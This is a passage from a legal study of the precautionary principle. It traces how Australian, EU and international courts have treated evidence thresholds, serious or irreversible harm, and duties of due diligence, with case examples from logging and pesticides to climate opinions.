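Preston interpreted the Australian version as shifting the burden of proof, although Principle 15 does not mention such a shift. Once a case meets both conditions, the decision-maker must assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it does not exist or is negligible. He reasoned that by the time anyone has proved a harm, it may be too late, or too difficult and costly, to change course.

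The shift applies only to the question of environmental damage, which is one part of the decision. Suppose a company wants to build a marina, and marine biologists have good but incomplete evidence that dredging would kill a seagrass meadow. If the company can't show that the danger is negligible, the council must assume that the meadow will die. It then weighs that loss against the jobs and moorings the marina would bring, and may still approve the project. Preston held that the assumed damage does not override economic and social factors.

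Schuijers doubts that this shifts the burden of proof. The principle applies only when there is uncertainty, and that same uncertainty would make it almost impossible for a developer to prove that there is no risk. She thinks it is more accurate to say that the principle lowers the standard of proof for whoever alleges the harm. If someone challenges the decision, officials would have to show either that the principle did not apply or that they applied it.

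Her description fits cases in which science cannot yet answer the question, but it fits less well when the developer can find the answer. A company that does not know whether a rare frog lives on its land can pay for a survey, and if the survey finds none, that may be enough to show that the threat is negligible. The burden is then useful because it falls on the party best placed to collect the missing evidence.

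The response must also be proportionate. Preston warned against using the principle to try to avoid all risks. He said the assessment of risk should err on the side of protecting the environment. He also recommended adaptive management, in which a developer proceeds step by step, monitors the effects and changes the plan if they are worse than expected. This offers little protection against damage that is permanent by the time anyone notices it, because the developer can no longer correct the mistake.

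Precaution may also conflict with other principles of sustainable development, such as fairness between generations. Preston (2017), in *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle*, writes that these principles sometimes reinforce one another and sometimes conflict, so decision-makers may have to weigh them against each other.

### The VicForests cases: evidence that was enough

VicForests, a company owned by the state of Victoria, logged public forests under a state code that required it to apply the precautionary principle. In *Environment East Gippsland Inc v VicForests* (2010), an environmental group sued to stop it from logging old-growth forest at Brown Mountain. Estcourt notes that Justice Osborn of the Supreme Court of Victoria adopted Preston's analysis. Osborn also considered whether adaptive management could deal with the threat and whether the measure the group wanted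 was proportionate.

Ecologists testified that the forest was suitable habitat for rare animals, including the giant burrowing frog and the spot-tailed quoll, and VicForests had not surveyed it adequately for them. Osborn barred the logging until it had done so. The group did not have to prove that animals would die, or even that all of these species lived there. Its evidence was still much stronger than the Cheltenham residents', because the experts could explain how the harm would happen. If the frogs were there, felling the trees would damage their habitat. A survey could resolve the main uncertainty, so ordering one was also a proportionate response.

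*Friends of Leadbeater's Possum Inc v VicForests (No 4)* (2020) concerned logging in the Central Highlands, north-east of Melbourne, where Leadbeater's possum and the greater glider, another tree-dwelling marsupial, live. Justice Mortimer of the Federal Court found that VicForests had not properly applied the precautionary principle and that its logging was unlawful. An appeal court overturned that result in 2021 on a separate point, about a federal exemption for logging, but upheld her findings on the principle.

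Schuijers notes that Mortimer took recent bushfires into account. A population that could recover from logging in one valley may not recover if fire has just burned the valleys around it. The same logging can therefore pose a greater and less reversible threat as the surrounding forest deteriorates. Justice Garde reasoned similarly in another VicForests case in 2022, about the tree geebung, a small tree that has to grow back from seed after a fire. He treated the effect of climate change on fire patterns as relevant to whether logging threatened it.

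None of these decisions turned on irreversibility. Extinction is both serious and irreversible, so the judges had no reason to separate the two words.

### Gelorup: a third condition?

Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia (2022) ruled on a case about preparatory work for a dam to hold mining waste in western Tasmania. An official acting for the environment minister had decided that the work did not need full approval. She listed several threats to the Tasmanian masked owl and acknowledged that little was known about how the owl used the site, but she did not say whether the threats were serious or irreversible. Moshinsky held that the official had to consider at least this question, which is the first condition of the precautionary principle. Because she had not, she had failed to take the principle into account.

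A community group relied on this ruling when it challenged a ring road near Bunbury, in Western Australia. The project area covered about 300 hectares, a third of it native vegetation. It included two threatened types of woodland, habitat for three species of black cockatoo and the home ranges of 73 critically endangered western ringtail possums. The state road authority believed that displaced possums would move elsewhere and survive. The environment department thought an unknown proportion would die, because western ringtails are naive about introduced predators, compete with another possum species for tree hollows and often die after relocation. The minister's delegate accepted the department's advice, applied the precautionary principle to the possums and approved the road with conditions.

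In the Federal Court of Australia case *Friends of the Gelorup Corridor Inc v Minister for the Environment* (2023), the group argued that the delegate should have asked whether the precautionary principle also applied to the cockatoos and the woodlands. All three appeal judges rejected this argument. They invited the group to identify any scientific uncertainty about either, and it could not. The delegate had already accepted that clearing would harm both. Because the damage was known, the principle did not apply, and she could weigh the damage against the benefits of the road. Evidence of harm can therefore be too strong as well as too weak to meet Preston's test, although opponents with strong evidence can still argue from the principle of prevention.

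The judges disagreed about how the principle applies to approvals. Justices Jackson and Kennett focused on the words "postponing a measure to prevent degradation of the environment". The federal act already prohibits projects that would significantly harm protected species unless the minister approves them. In their view, an approval relaxes that protection and a refusal leaves it in place, so neither decision postpones a protective measure. Read literally, the principle does not directly apply to the minister's decision. The law firm Maddocks' commentary *A cautious approach to the precautionary principle* (2023) describes this as a third condition in addition to Preston's two, although the judges did not call it that.

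They still had to explain why parliament had listed approvals among the decisions to which the principle applies. They answered that an official must "take account of" the principle by reasoning consistently with it, even where it does not apply directly. An official need not ask separately about each species, but a court could still set aside an approval if the official's reasoning conflicted with the principle. The trial judge had compared the principle to the instruction that a jury must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. The principle governs how certain the decision-maker has to be and is not itself a reason for or against the road.

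Feutrill agreed that it is a rule about evidence, but saw "no real difficulty" in applying it to approvals. A refusal can be a measure to prevent damage, and so can a condition attached to an approval. His reading is probably the better one, because it gives effect to parliament's decision to list approvals and matches the practice in New South Wales, where Preston developed his test in a dispute over whether to grant planning permission. The literal reading also depends on a law that prohibits harmful projects by default. If an activity is lawful until a regulator restricts it, delaying the restriction plainly postpones a measure, and the third condition would be easy to meet.

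Irreversibility did not affect the outcome at Gelorup, although the facts raised the issue. The road authority had six months from the start of work to submit a plan for "offsets", which compensate for lost habitat by protecting or improving habitat elsewhere, and nine months to satisfy the minister that the plan was good enough. If it failed, clearing had to stop. Jackson and Kennett acknowledged that by then the work might already have destroyed the habitat, so that stopping would do little or nothing to protect it. But they regarded this as a criticism of the decision's merits, and they could only decide whether the decision was lawful. In the Telstra case, Preston could have weighed such an objection because he was deciding in the council's place.

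## Precaution in EU law, where irreversibility is not the trigger

Australian judges interpret statutes that contain the words "serious or irreversible damage", but EU judges had no such wording to start from. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires environmental policy to be "based on the precautionary principle" and lists prevention as a separate principle. It does not define precaution or specify what kind of harm calls for it.

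*The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies* (Ferri, 2025), a study of how the EU courts have used the principle, traces the clause to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Governments signed that treaty four months before the Rio summit, so they could not have copied Principle 15, although the similar Bergen formula was already two years old. Later treaties kept the clause but still did not define the principle, so the European Commission and the courts had to work out what it meant.

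### The Commission's guidance

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to carry them out, published its guidance, the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle*, in 2000. Two years earlier, in a case brought by the United States and Canada, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had ruled against a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Communication does not change the treaty or any other law, but the EU courts may check whether EU institutions have followed guidelines they have published.

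According to the Communication, the principle applies when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" that possible dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health may be inconsistent with the level of protection the EU has chosen. The test under Principle 15 is how bad the damage might be, whereas the Commission compares the risk with a standard that politicians set. If they have promised very pure drinking water, a suspected contaminant could meet the Commission's test even if its effects would be mild and temporary.

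The Commission quoted Rio's Principle 15 in full in its chapter on international law, and referred in passing to risks that "may have serious consequences" if nobody acts. Outside that quotation, it mentions reversibility only in its instructions for scientists, who should consider the extent, persistence and reversibility of possible damage and whether it might be delayed.

The scientific evaluation comes first, and it has four steps. Experts identify the hazard, work out how its effects vary with the dose, estimate how much people or wildlife are exposed to it, and combine these findings into a description of the risk. They should attempt all four steps, but missing data need not prevent action. The European Commission also wanted decision-makers to take account of minority opinions held by credible and reputable scientists. Preston's test in Australia left open whether they should.

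Politicians then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may do nothing, fund research, warn the public or ban the product. Any measure they adopt should meet these conditions:

- It must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban may go too far, but is sometimes the only adequate response.
- It must not discriminate, for example by treating an imported product more harshly than a comparable domestic one.
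- It must be consistent with measures already in force for similar risks that scientists understand better.
- It must rest on a comparison of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- Officials must review it as the science develops. They may keep it for as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk is still too high for society to accept.

The comparison of costs and benefits goes beyond Rio's requirement that measures be "cost-effective". The comparison is not purely economic, and the Commission gives public health more weight than money.

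The Commission adds in its summary that measures should be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. EU law already does this for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which companies may not sell until they have shown them to be safe enough. For other products, the Commission accepted that authorities might place the burden of proof on the producer in a particular case, but rejected doing so as a general rule.

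The guidance comes closest to the reasoning behind irreversibility when it discusses harm that appears ten or twenty years after exposure. By the time workers develop tumours from a solvent, nobody can undo their exposure. Regulators can reduce such a risk only while the exposure is happening, so the Commission told them to count long-term effects when judging whether rapid action is proportionate. The fact that harm cannot be corrected later therefore helps to justify an early measure, but regulators can also use the principle when harm is reversible.

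### The export ban on British beef

Vets first detected bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in Britain in 1986. In March 1996 scientists reported a probable link between BSE and an incurable, fatal brain disease in humans. A week later the Commission temporarily banned Britain from exporting cattle, beef and products made from them. The science was incomplete. The British government asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to annul the ban.

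The court upheld the ban in 1998, in that case and in a related one involving Britain's National Farmers' Union. It held that when the existence or extent of risks to human health is uncertain, the institutions may act before "the reality and seriousness of those risks" are entirely clear. The judges drew support from the treaty's provisions on the environment. Ferri notes that they never expressly mentioned the precautionary principle, although later courts and most scholars have treated the judgment as the principle's first real application.

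An incurable, fatal disease is both serious and irreversible on any reading, but the judges did not make seriousness or irreversibility a condition for acting. They considered the seriousness of the risk and the urgency of the situation when deciding whether the ban was proportionate.

### Pfizer and Alpharma: the bar on hypothetical risk

For decades farmers added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed because it made the animals grow faster on less food. Many scientists warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance to humans, leaving doctors without effective drugs for some dangerous infections. In December 1998 the Council, in which the EU's national governments adopt laws, banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives, although nobody had yet proved that their use in feed caused resistance in humans.

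Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, and Alpharma was the largest European supplier of another, bacitracin zinc. Both companies sued. In the summer of 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, refused to suspend the ban while the cases continued. The court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) explained that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health.

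The companies argued that the Council had pursued "zero risk" and put politics before science, but they lost in September 2002. The lower court's reasoning in the two cases is nearly identical. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), it held that authorities do not need conclusive proof that a risk is real or that its effects would be serious. But they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, one "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The scientific data available when they act must adequately support the risk. The judges excluded hypothetical risks because nobody can prove a complete absence of risk, the same reason Preston later gave in the Telstra case.

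The court also said that scientists should estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be, while politicians should decide how much risk society should accept and what to do if the risk exceeds that level. Because scientific advice guards against arbitrary decisions, it must be excellent, independent and transparent.

In Pfizer's case, the Council had banned virginiamycin even though the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found too little evidence that it posed a risk and had not advised a ban. According to a court press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the judges held that the committee's advice did not bind the Council. To depart from it, the institutions had to examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially, including the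 committee's reasons, and the judges found that they had.

Nobody had asked the committee for an opinion on bacitracin zinc. The court allowed this omission only as an exception, because research on related antibiotics already suggested that resistance could spread.

Scholars disagree about how much evidence these judgments require. Ferri cites Anne-May Janssen and Marjolein van Asselt, who argue that the judges treated uncertainty as the absence of full safety, which leaves a court with little to review. Elen Stokes thinks the judges tended to require solid evidence of harm. The outcomes support Janssen and van Asselt's view, since the judges upheld one ban despite a contrary scientific opinion and the other without an opinion specific to the product. But the rule against acting on hypothetical risk does have some effect. In 2004 the Court of Justice ruled against Dutch restrictions on foods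 with added vitamins and minerals, largely because the Dutch authorities lacked scientific data to support their assessment.

*Monsanto* (2003) concerned Italy's provisional ban on foods made from certain kinds of genetically modified maize. *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, a commentary on the judgment, describes it as the first in which the Court of Justice directly invoked the precautionary principle for a ban of this kind by a member state. The court required "specific evidence" from which one could reasonably conclude that the ban was necessary to avoid potential risks to health, though that evidence could leave some scientific uncertainty.

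### Artegodan: a general principle of EU law

The treaty names precaution only in its chapter on the environment, but the disputes over beef and antibiotics were mainly about human health. The Court of First Instance addressed this gap in *Artegodan* (2002) by describing precaution as a general principle of EU law. The principle requires authorities to take appropriate measures against "specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment" and to put these interests before economic ones. Alemanno (2007), in *The Shaping of the Precautionary Principle by European Courts*, credits the EU courts with turning precaution from "a mere state of mind" into a general principle.

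Artegodan sold an appetite suppressant containing amfepramone, a drug similar to amphetamine. In March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw such medicines from sale, relying on experts who had applied a new test of whether the medicines worked. The court annulled the order because the Commission had no power to make it. It added that, even with that power, the Commission could have ordered withdrawal only on grounds specified in the law on medicines, such as proven harmfulness or lack of effect. The General Court's *Artegodan GmbH v European Commission* (2010), a later judgment on the company's claim for damages, explains that the Commission had no new data and had identified no new potential risk. A change in the experts' test was not enough to justify withdrawal without one or the other.

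On appeal in 2003, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment solely because the Commission lacked the power to act, and did not rule on the other grounds. The lower court's broad definition of the principle did not affect the result and is therefore weaker authority than its frequent repetition suggests. But other cases also support the principle's wider scope. The Court of Justice had already extended precautionary reasoning to health in the BSE judgments, and has applied the principle to health many times since.

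### Waddenzee: no reasonable scientific doubt

In *Waddenzee* (2004), two Dutch conservation groups challenged licences to dredge for cockles in the Wadden Sea, a shallow coastal area of mudflats where large numbers of birds feed. The EU's Habitats Directive protects the site. Under the directive, authorities must assess any project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, and may normally approve it only once they are sure it will not harm the site's "integrity".

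The Court of Justice used the precautionary principle to interpret both steps. The authorities must assess the project unless objective information rules out a significant effect. They may then approve it only if "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" that it will leave the site's integrity unharmed. An effect is significant if it is likely to undermine the site's conservation objectives, whether or not the damage would be permanent.

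This is much stricter than the rule for antibiotics. The judges in *Pfizer* asked whether the Council was entitled to impose a ban despite scientific uncertainty, while under *Waddenzee* such uncertainty obliges the authorities to refuse permission. It is also stricter than the Australian test, which lets officials weigh the assumed damage against a project's economic benefits. Under the Habitats Directive, a project that fails the assessment can go ahead only if there is no alternative, there are imperative reasons of overriding public interest, and the state compensates for the damage to the network of protected sites.

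The stricter rule comes from the directive's wording, which allows approval only when it is certain that the site will be safe. The rule does not apply to every product or activity in the EU.

### From fuel additives to bees

In *Afton* (2010), the producer of MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese, challenged an EU law that limited its use and required warning labels. Scientists were unsure whether burning MMT endangered health. The Court of Justice upheld the law, using a formula that recurs throughout its judgments. Authorities must first identify the possible harm, then assess the risk comprehensively using the most reliable data and the latest international research. If the results remain inconclusive but "the likelihood of real harm to public health persists should the risk materialise", they may restrict the product, provided the restrictions are objective and do not discriminate.

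The court applied the same formula in *Gowan* (2010). The Commission had approved fenarimol, a fungicide, for only 18 months and only for certain crops, because of concern that it might disrupt hormones. Its maker objected that the scientific assessment had supported a wider approval. The court accepted the restrictions as a compromise while scientists were still developing methods to test for such effects.

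In *Blaise* (2019), French activists prosecuted for damaging containers of weedkiller, including glyphosate-based products, argued in their defence that the EU's pesticide regulation was too lax to satisfy the precautionary principle. The Court of Justice confirmed that lawmakers must comply with the principle when they write such rules, but found nothing that made the regulation invalid. Manufacturers pay for the tests and submit the results, but the authorities must examine them independently and take other reliable evidence into account.

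The judges reviewed the regulation only for manifest error, because lawmakers had to balance several aims and make complex technical judgments. They upheld the rules, but did not decide whether glyphosate is safe or whether every authority applies the rules well.

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides after the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) identified risks to bees. Bayer, which made two of them, challenged the restrictions and lost, first in the lower court in 2018 and then on appeal in 2021 (*Bayer*). The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not need an exhaustive risk assessment, because one may be impossible when the science is uncertain. It also held that the Commission did not have to wait for ongoing studies that might cast doubt on the existing data.

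One of Bayer's chemicals, imidacloprid, is the active ingredient of Gaucho. Saddier could bring Gaucho under France's constitutional standard only by counting the suspected bee deaths as irreversible. The EU judges upheld restrictions on imidacloprid without having to decide whether bee populations could recover, because the pesticide regulation's test was whether the chemicals had unacceptable effects on bee colonies.

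The other insecticide in Saddier's table, Régent, contains fipronil. The day Bayer lost in the lower court, BASF largely won its case against the Commission's restrictions on fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting and of not acting. The judges called the duty to make that assessment a specific expression of proportionality. EU courts rarely question a regulator's judgment of the risk, but they are more willing to annul a measure when the regulator has skipped a required step.

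### Does irreversibility play any part?

The table lists what each judgment required before precaution could apply. Something counts as required only if a measure would have failed without it, so harm that was merely present in the facts does not count.

| Judgment | Harm the authorities feared | What the judges asked for | Serious harm required? | Irreversible harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
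| BSE (1998) | A fatal human disease | Uncertainty about a risk to health | No | No |
| *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* (2002) | Antibiotic resistance in humans | A risk that scientific data adequately support | Not by the principle, though the feed law required "serious reasons" | No, but reversibility is a factor |
| *Artegodan* (2002) | Side effects of appetite suppressants | A specific potential risk to health, safety or the environment | No | No |
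| *Waddenzee* (2004) | Damage to a protected site | Reasonable scientific doubt about the site's integrity | No, a "significant" effect on the site | No |
| *Afton* and *Gowan* (2010) | Possible poisoning or hormone disruption | A likelihood of "real harm" if the risk materialises | No | No |
| *Blaise* (2019) | Illness from pesticides | Uncertainty about a risk to health | No | No |
| *Bayer* (2021) | Losses of bees | New evidence of possibly unacceptable effects | No | No |

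These cases support the claim that a plausible risk to health or the environment triggers precaution in EU law, as long as "plausible" means supported by scientific data. They are weaker evidence that a trivial risk would be enough. Fatal disease, antibiotic resistance and the loss of pollinators are all serious, so the judges seldom had to consider minor harm.

The EFTA Court, a non-EU court that applies single-market rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, considered a milder hazard in 2001, when it ruled against Norway's ban on cornflakes with added vitamins and iron. In that case, *Kellogg's*, it said that precaution requires a likelihood of "considerable harm". The Court of Justice has cited *Kellogg's* several times, but its own formula refers to "real harm", which could mean substantial harm or simply harm that is not imaginary. If a case ever depends on which meaning is correct,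 a company could cite *Kellogg's* to argue that precaution does not cover trivial harm.

Lawmakers can also set a higher threshold than the general precautionary principle. In *Fidenato* (2017), Italy had banned growing a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised. The relevant regulation allowed emergency measures only where a product was evidently likely to pose a "serious risk" to health or the environment, and the Court of Justice held that Italy could not use the precautionary principle to avoid that condition. The trigger therefore depends partly on the statute. Similarly, the EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" as the trigger for extra duties covering the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

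Irreversibility can affect whether an authority acts, so the other half of the claim, that it at most affects how strong a measure may be, understates its role. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance listed "the persistency or reversibility" of the effects among the factors that authorities may consider when they decide how much risk is unacceptable, which they do before choosing a measure. If two food dyes were equally likely to cause a rash, but the rash from one faded within a week and the other left permanent scars, an authority could tolerate the first dye and restrict the second. Irreversibility would then determine whether the authority acted, even though the law does not make it a condition for acting.

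Permanence can also be decisive under the Habitats Directive. In *Sweetman* (2013), a planned road near Galway, Ireland, would have destroyed about 1.5 hectares of limestone pavement, a rare habitat that took thousands of years to form. The Court of Justice held that the lasting and irreparable loss of even part of such a habitat harms a site's integrity if the site was designated to protect that habitat. The authorities therefore could not approve the road under the normal procedure. A small loss counted because it was permanent, much as a literal reading of Rio's "or" would allow. Permanence helped establish a breach of the directive, but it was not a condition for applying the precautionary principle.

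### Where the courts have gone since

The EU courts continue to give regulators wide discretion. Ferri finds that they usually intervene only if an EU institution has made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion, and that they tend to examine national measures more closely. The courts have also extended precaution to new subjects without requiring that the harm be irreversible.

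In *Pesce* (2016), the Court of Justice upheld an order to fell trees in southern Italy to stop *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium associated with the rapid drying-out of olive trees. Landowners had to remove every plant that could host the bacterium within 100 metres of an infected one, even if it looked healthy. EFSA had found a significant correlation between the bacterium and the drying-out, but had not proved that the bacterium caused it. The judges repeated the formula about risks to "human health", although the order was meant to protect plants.

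The olive growers' case also shows a weakness in any rule that considers only whether the threatened harm is irreversible. A century-old tree is as hard to replace when it is felled as when the disease kills it. The court assessed the growers' loss in terms of proportionality and property rights, and concluded that the spread of the disease justified the loss.

In *PAN Europe* (2023), a Belgian case brought by environmental groups, the Court of Justice used precaution to limit an exception rather than to justify a new restriction. EU pesticide law lets governments authorise a product for up to 120 days in an emergency, if they cannot contain a danger to crops by any other reasonable means. Some governments had used this exception year after year. The Court held that they could not use it to allow seeds treated with pesticides that the Commission had expressly banned for seed treatment. The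 products at issue included two of the three neonicotinoids restricted in 2013.

The same group, PAN Europe, also challenged pesticide authorisations in the Netherlands. In April 2024 the Court of Justice held that national authorities must consider current scientific knowledge about hormone-disrupting effects when they decide whether to authorise a product, even if the EU has already approved its active ingredient.

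*Nordic Info* (2023) extended the precautionary principle the furthest, applying it to the movement of people rather than to products. In the summer of 2020 Belgium temporarily banned non-essential travel to and from countries it classified as high-risk because of COVID-19. A travel agency that had cancelled its trips to Sweden sued the Belgian state. The Court of Justice accepted that precaution gave governments some discretion to restrict travel, and left the Belgian court to check whether the ban was proportionate. That court had to ask whether it was evident, from what people knew at the time, that masks, distancing and regular testing would have worked as well.

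By 2020 the virus was known to be dangerous, but it was uncertain which measures would contain it. Ferri cites the lawyer Vincent Delhomme, who thinks the judgment probably shifted the assessment of uncertainty from whether a risk exists to whether the measures against it are effective. This gives governments more room than the earlier cases did, because they may adopt a strict measure before anyone knows whether a milder one would be enough. Ferri also describes a wider tendency for judges to treat precaution as part of the proportionality test. If that continues, lawyers will probably argue about irreversibility mainly when they compare the damage a measure might prevent with the damage it would cause.

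## Permission or duty: what international courts say the standard requires

The EU courts work under a treaty that makes precaution part of the law. International judges often have no such clause, because the states before them may have agreed to little more than the Rio Declaration, which is not binding. The two courts that have dealt with the Principle 15 standard most often are the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which hears disputes about the oceans.

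A precautionary rule can have three strengths. It may permit a government to act before scientists are certain, oblige it to act, or require whoever proposes an activity to prove it safe. Suppose a fish farm wants to use a new drug in a bay that two countries share, and incomplete studies suggest that the drug kills lobsters. Under a permission, the farm's government may restrict the drug at once, and the country that exports the drug can't complain that the studies were incomplete. Under a duty, the neighbouring country can complain if the farm's government ignores the studies. Under a proof rule, the farm, or the government defending it, must show that the lobsters are safe, and it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

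Principle 15, which only rules out one excuse for delay, lies somewhere between a permission and a duty.

### Permission and its limits

World trade law most clearly permits governments to act before the evidence is complete. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government must normally base its restrictions on a risk assessment. If the scientific evidence is insufficient, the government may adopt provisional restrictions, but it must look for the missing evidence and review the restrictions within a reasonable time.

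The Europeans defended their ban on hormone-treated beef without relying on this exception. They argued that precaution was a rule of customary law, or at least a general principle, and that it affected how much risk assessment the agreement required. The United States replied that precaution was only an "approach". In its *Hormones* ruling of 1998, the Appellate Body thought it unnecessary, and probably imprudent, to decide who was right. It held that the principle, whatever its status, could not override the explicit requirement of a risk assessment. But it allowed governments to rely on minority views from qualified and respected scientists.

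A trade panel left the same question open in *Biotech* (2006), after the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving genetically modified crops. The panel observed that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law. It also ruled against bans that six EU countries had imposed on products the EU had already approved. Those governments could not use the exception for insufficient evidence, because the EU's own scientific committees had found enough evidence to assess the products' risks. A government therefore can't use the exception merely because it disagrees with an adequate assessment.

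The ICJ set a stricter limit in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros, partly because it feared harm to the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. It pleaded "necessity", a defence that excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

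The judges accepted that the environment was an essential interest but held that uncertainty alone could not establish a peril. A distant danger could count as imminent only if it was already certain and inevitable. Hungary also had alternatives, such as adding gravel to the riverbed or treating the river water. Under the ruling, a state that has promised to build a dam needs much stronger evidence to break its promise than it would have needed to refuse at the start. The ruling does not prevent governments from taking precautions that are otherwise lawful.

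### From caution to a duty

ITLOS first ordered states to take precautions in a dispute over southern bluefin tuna. Australia, New Zealand and Japan agreed that the stock was at its lowest level in history. Japan nevertheless began an experimental fishing programme, arguing that scientists needed it to judge whether the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand believed that the extra catches might endanger the stock, and asked ITLOS to order all three countries to follow the precautionary principle until arbitrators had heard the case.

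In *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999), the ITLOS judges said they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. They still ordered the three countries to keep to their last agreed quotas and to count any experimental catch against them, unless they agreed otherwise. The judges wrote that the parties should act with "prudence and caution", avoiding the phrase "precautionary principle". The order imposed a binding but temporary duty, and arbitrators revoked it in 2000 because they had no jurisdiction over the dispute.

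Two years later Ireland asked the tribunal to stop Britain from opening the MOX plant at Sellafield, which would make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Ireland feared radioactive pollution of the Irish Sea, while Britain said the risk was infinitesimal. ITLOS let Britain open the plant because it found no urgent need to suspend it during the short wait for arbitrators, but held that prudence and caution required the two countries to cooperate and share information about the risks. Hansard (2001), the record of the British parliament, reproduces part of the order, which required them to begin consultations "forthwith" and exchange further information about possible consequences for the Irish Sea.

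The tribunal explained the legal basis for such duties in an opinion on deep-sea mining. A company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it, and the International Seabed Authority, which regulates this mining, asked what a sponsoring state must do. In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the tribunal's seabed chamber noted that the Authority's regulations required sponsors to apply Principle 15. This requirement turned a non-binding statement into an obligation, but only for the activities the regulations covered.

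The chamber then found that, independently of the regulations, precaution is also part of the "due diligence" that sponsoring states owe. Due diligence means making the efforts that a responsible state would make, without guaranteeing the result. A state fails in this duty if it disregards the risks of an activity when scientific evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

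"Plausible indications" is an evidence floor, the least evidence of a threat that a court accepts before precaution applies. The floor is low, though a mere guess would probably not meet it. The chamber had just noted that Principle 15 covers only serious or irreversible damage, but it did not repeat this condition when it described due diligence. A sponsor might therefore breach its duty by ignoring a risk of moderate, repairable damage. The chamber balanced this by requiring more care where the danger is greater. Prospecting for minerals usually requires less care than mining them, and new knowledge can make existing safeguards inadequate.

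In May 2024 the full tribunal applied this reasoning to climate change, in an opinion requested by a group of small island states. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention precaution, but the judges found it implicit in the convention's definition of marine pollution, which includes substances likely to cause harm as well as those that already have. They concluded in paragraph 213 that states must apply the precautionary approach when they regulate greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. They added in paragraph 242 that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards or does not adequately account for the risks, even when evidence of their probability and severity is insufficient. The opinion extended the duty from the few states that sponsor seabed miners to all of the convention's parties, of which there are about 170.

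The ICJ adopted the seabed chamber's reasoning in its climate opinion of July 2025, the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The judges agreed with ITLOS that a state which disregards plausible indications of risk does not meet its obligation of due diligence. The preceding paragraph of the opinion, read alone, would make precaution a recommendation, because the court wrote there that states are "required" to take appropriate measures where reliable scientific evidence shows a risk of significant harm, but "should" not delay preventive action where the science is uncertain.

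They also described what diligence requires. A state must do more as harm becomes more probable or more serious, and it must actively look for the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is. A state that lacks the resources to obtain or use that information may not be at fault. States must also be prudent in using a technology that reduces one risk but creates others. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads the opinion as requiring states to do their utmost to mitigate climate change under both treaties and customary law.

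Human rights courts have derived a similar duty from individual rights. *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) concerned a gold mine near Baia Mare that used cyanide. In January 2000 one of its dams gave way and released about 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water. A father and son who lived nearby complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the pollution had worsened the son's asthma. They could not prove this, but the court still found that Romania had violated their right to respect for private and family life. It held that a serious risk to their health and well-being obliged the government to assess the danger and inform the public, and that the government had done neither properly.

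The Inter-American Court of Human Rights generalised the duty in a 2017 advisory opinion. It said that, to protect the rights to life and personal integrity, states must take effective precautionary measures when there are plausible indications that an activity could do severe or irreversible damage to the environment. This test combines the seabed chamber's minimum standard of evidence with a threshold of harm close to the Rio Declaration's. In its 2025 opinion on the climate emergency, the court required enhanced due diligence.

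Advisory opinions are authoritative statements of duties that the judges believe already exist. A claimant can cite them in a later lawsuit, but they do not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case. No court has yet used the "plausible indications" formula to hold a state liable for damage, so the minimum evidence it requires remains uncertain.

### Whether the standard binds every state

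Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as legally binding. It applies even to states that have signed no relevant treaty. In 2011 the seabed chamber saw "a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law", and pointed to the growing number of treaties that repeat Principle 15. It did not say that the approach was already custom. In a note, the American Society of International Law (ASIL) called the remark about a trend perhaps the most significant of the chamber's remarks on precaution.

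The ICJ could have settled the matter in 2025 but did not. It classified the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as customary law, but listed the "precautionary approach or principle" separately, among guiding principles that help judges interpret and apply other rules. By using both terms, it also avoided the old dispute over whether precaution is an approach or a principle.

International law also recognises "general principles of law", a source distinct from custom. *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* criticises the other ICJ judges for declining to discuss precaution as a general principle in a 2010 case, although both parties had invoked such principles. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) calls precaution a general principle of international law and argues that states therefore already have a duty to regulate AI.

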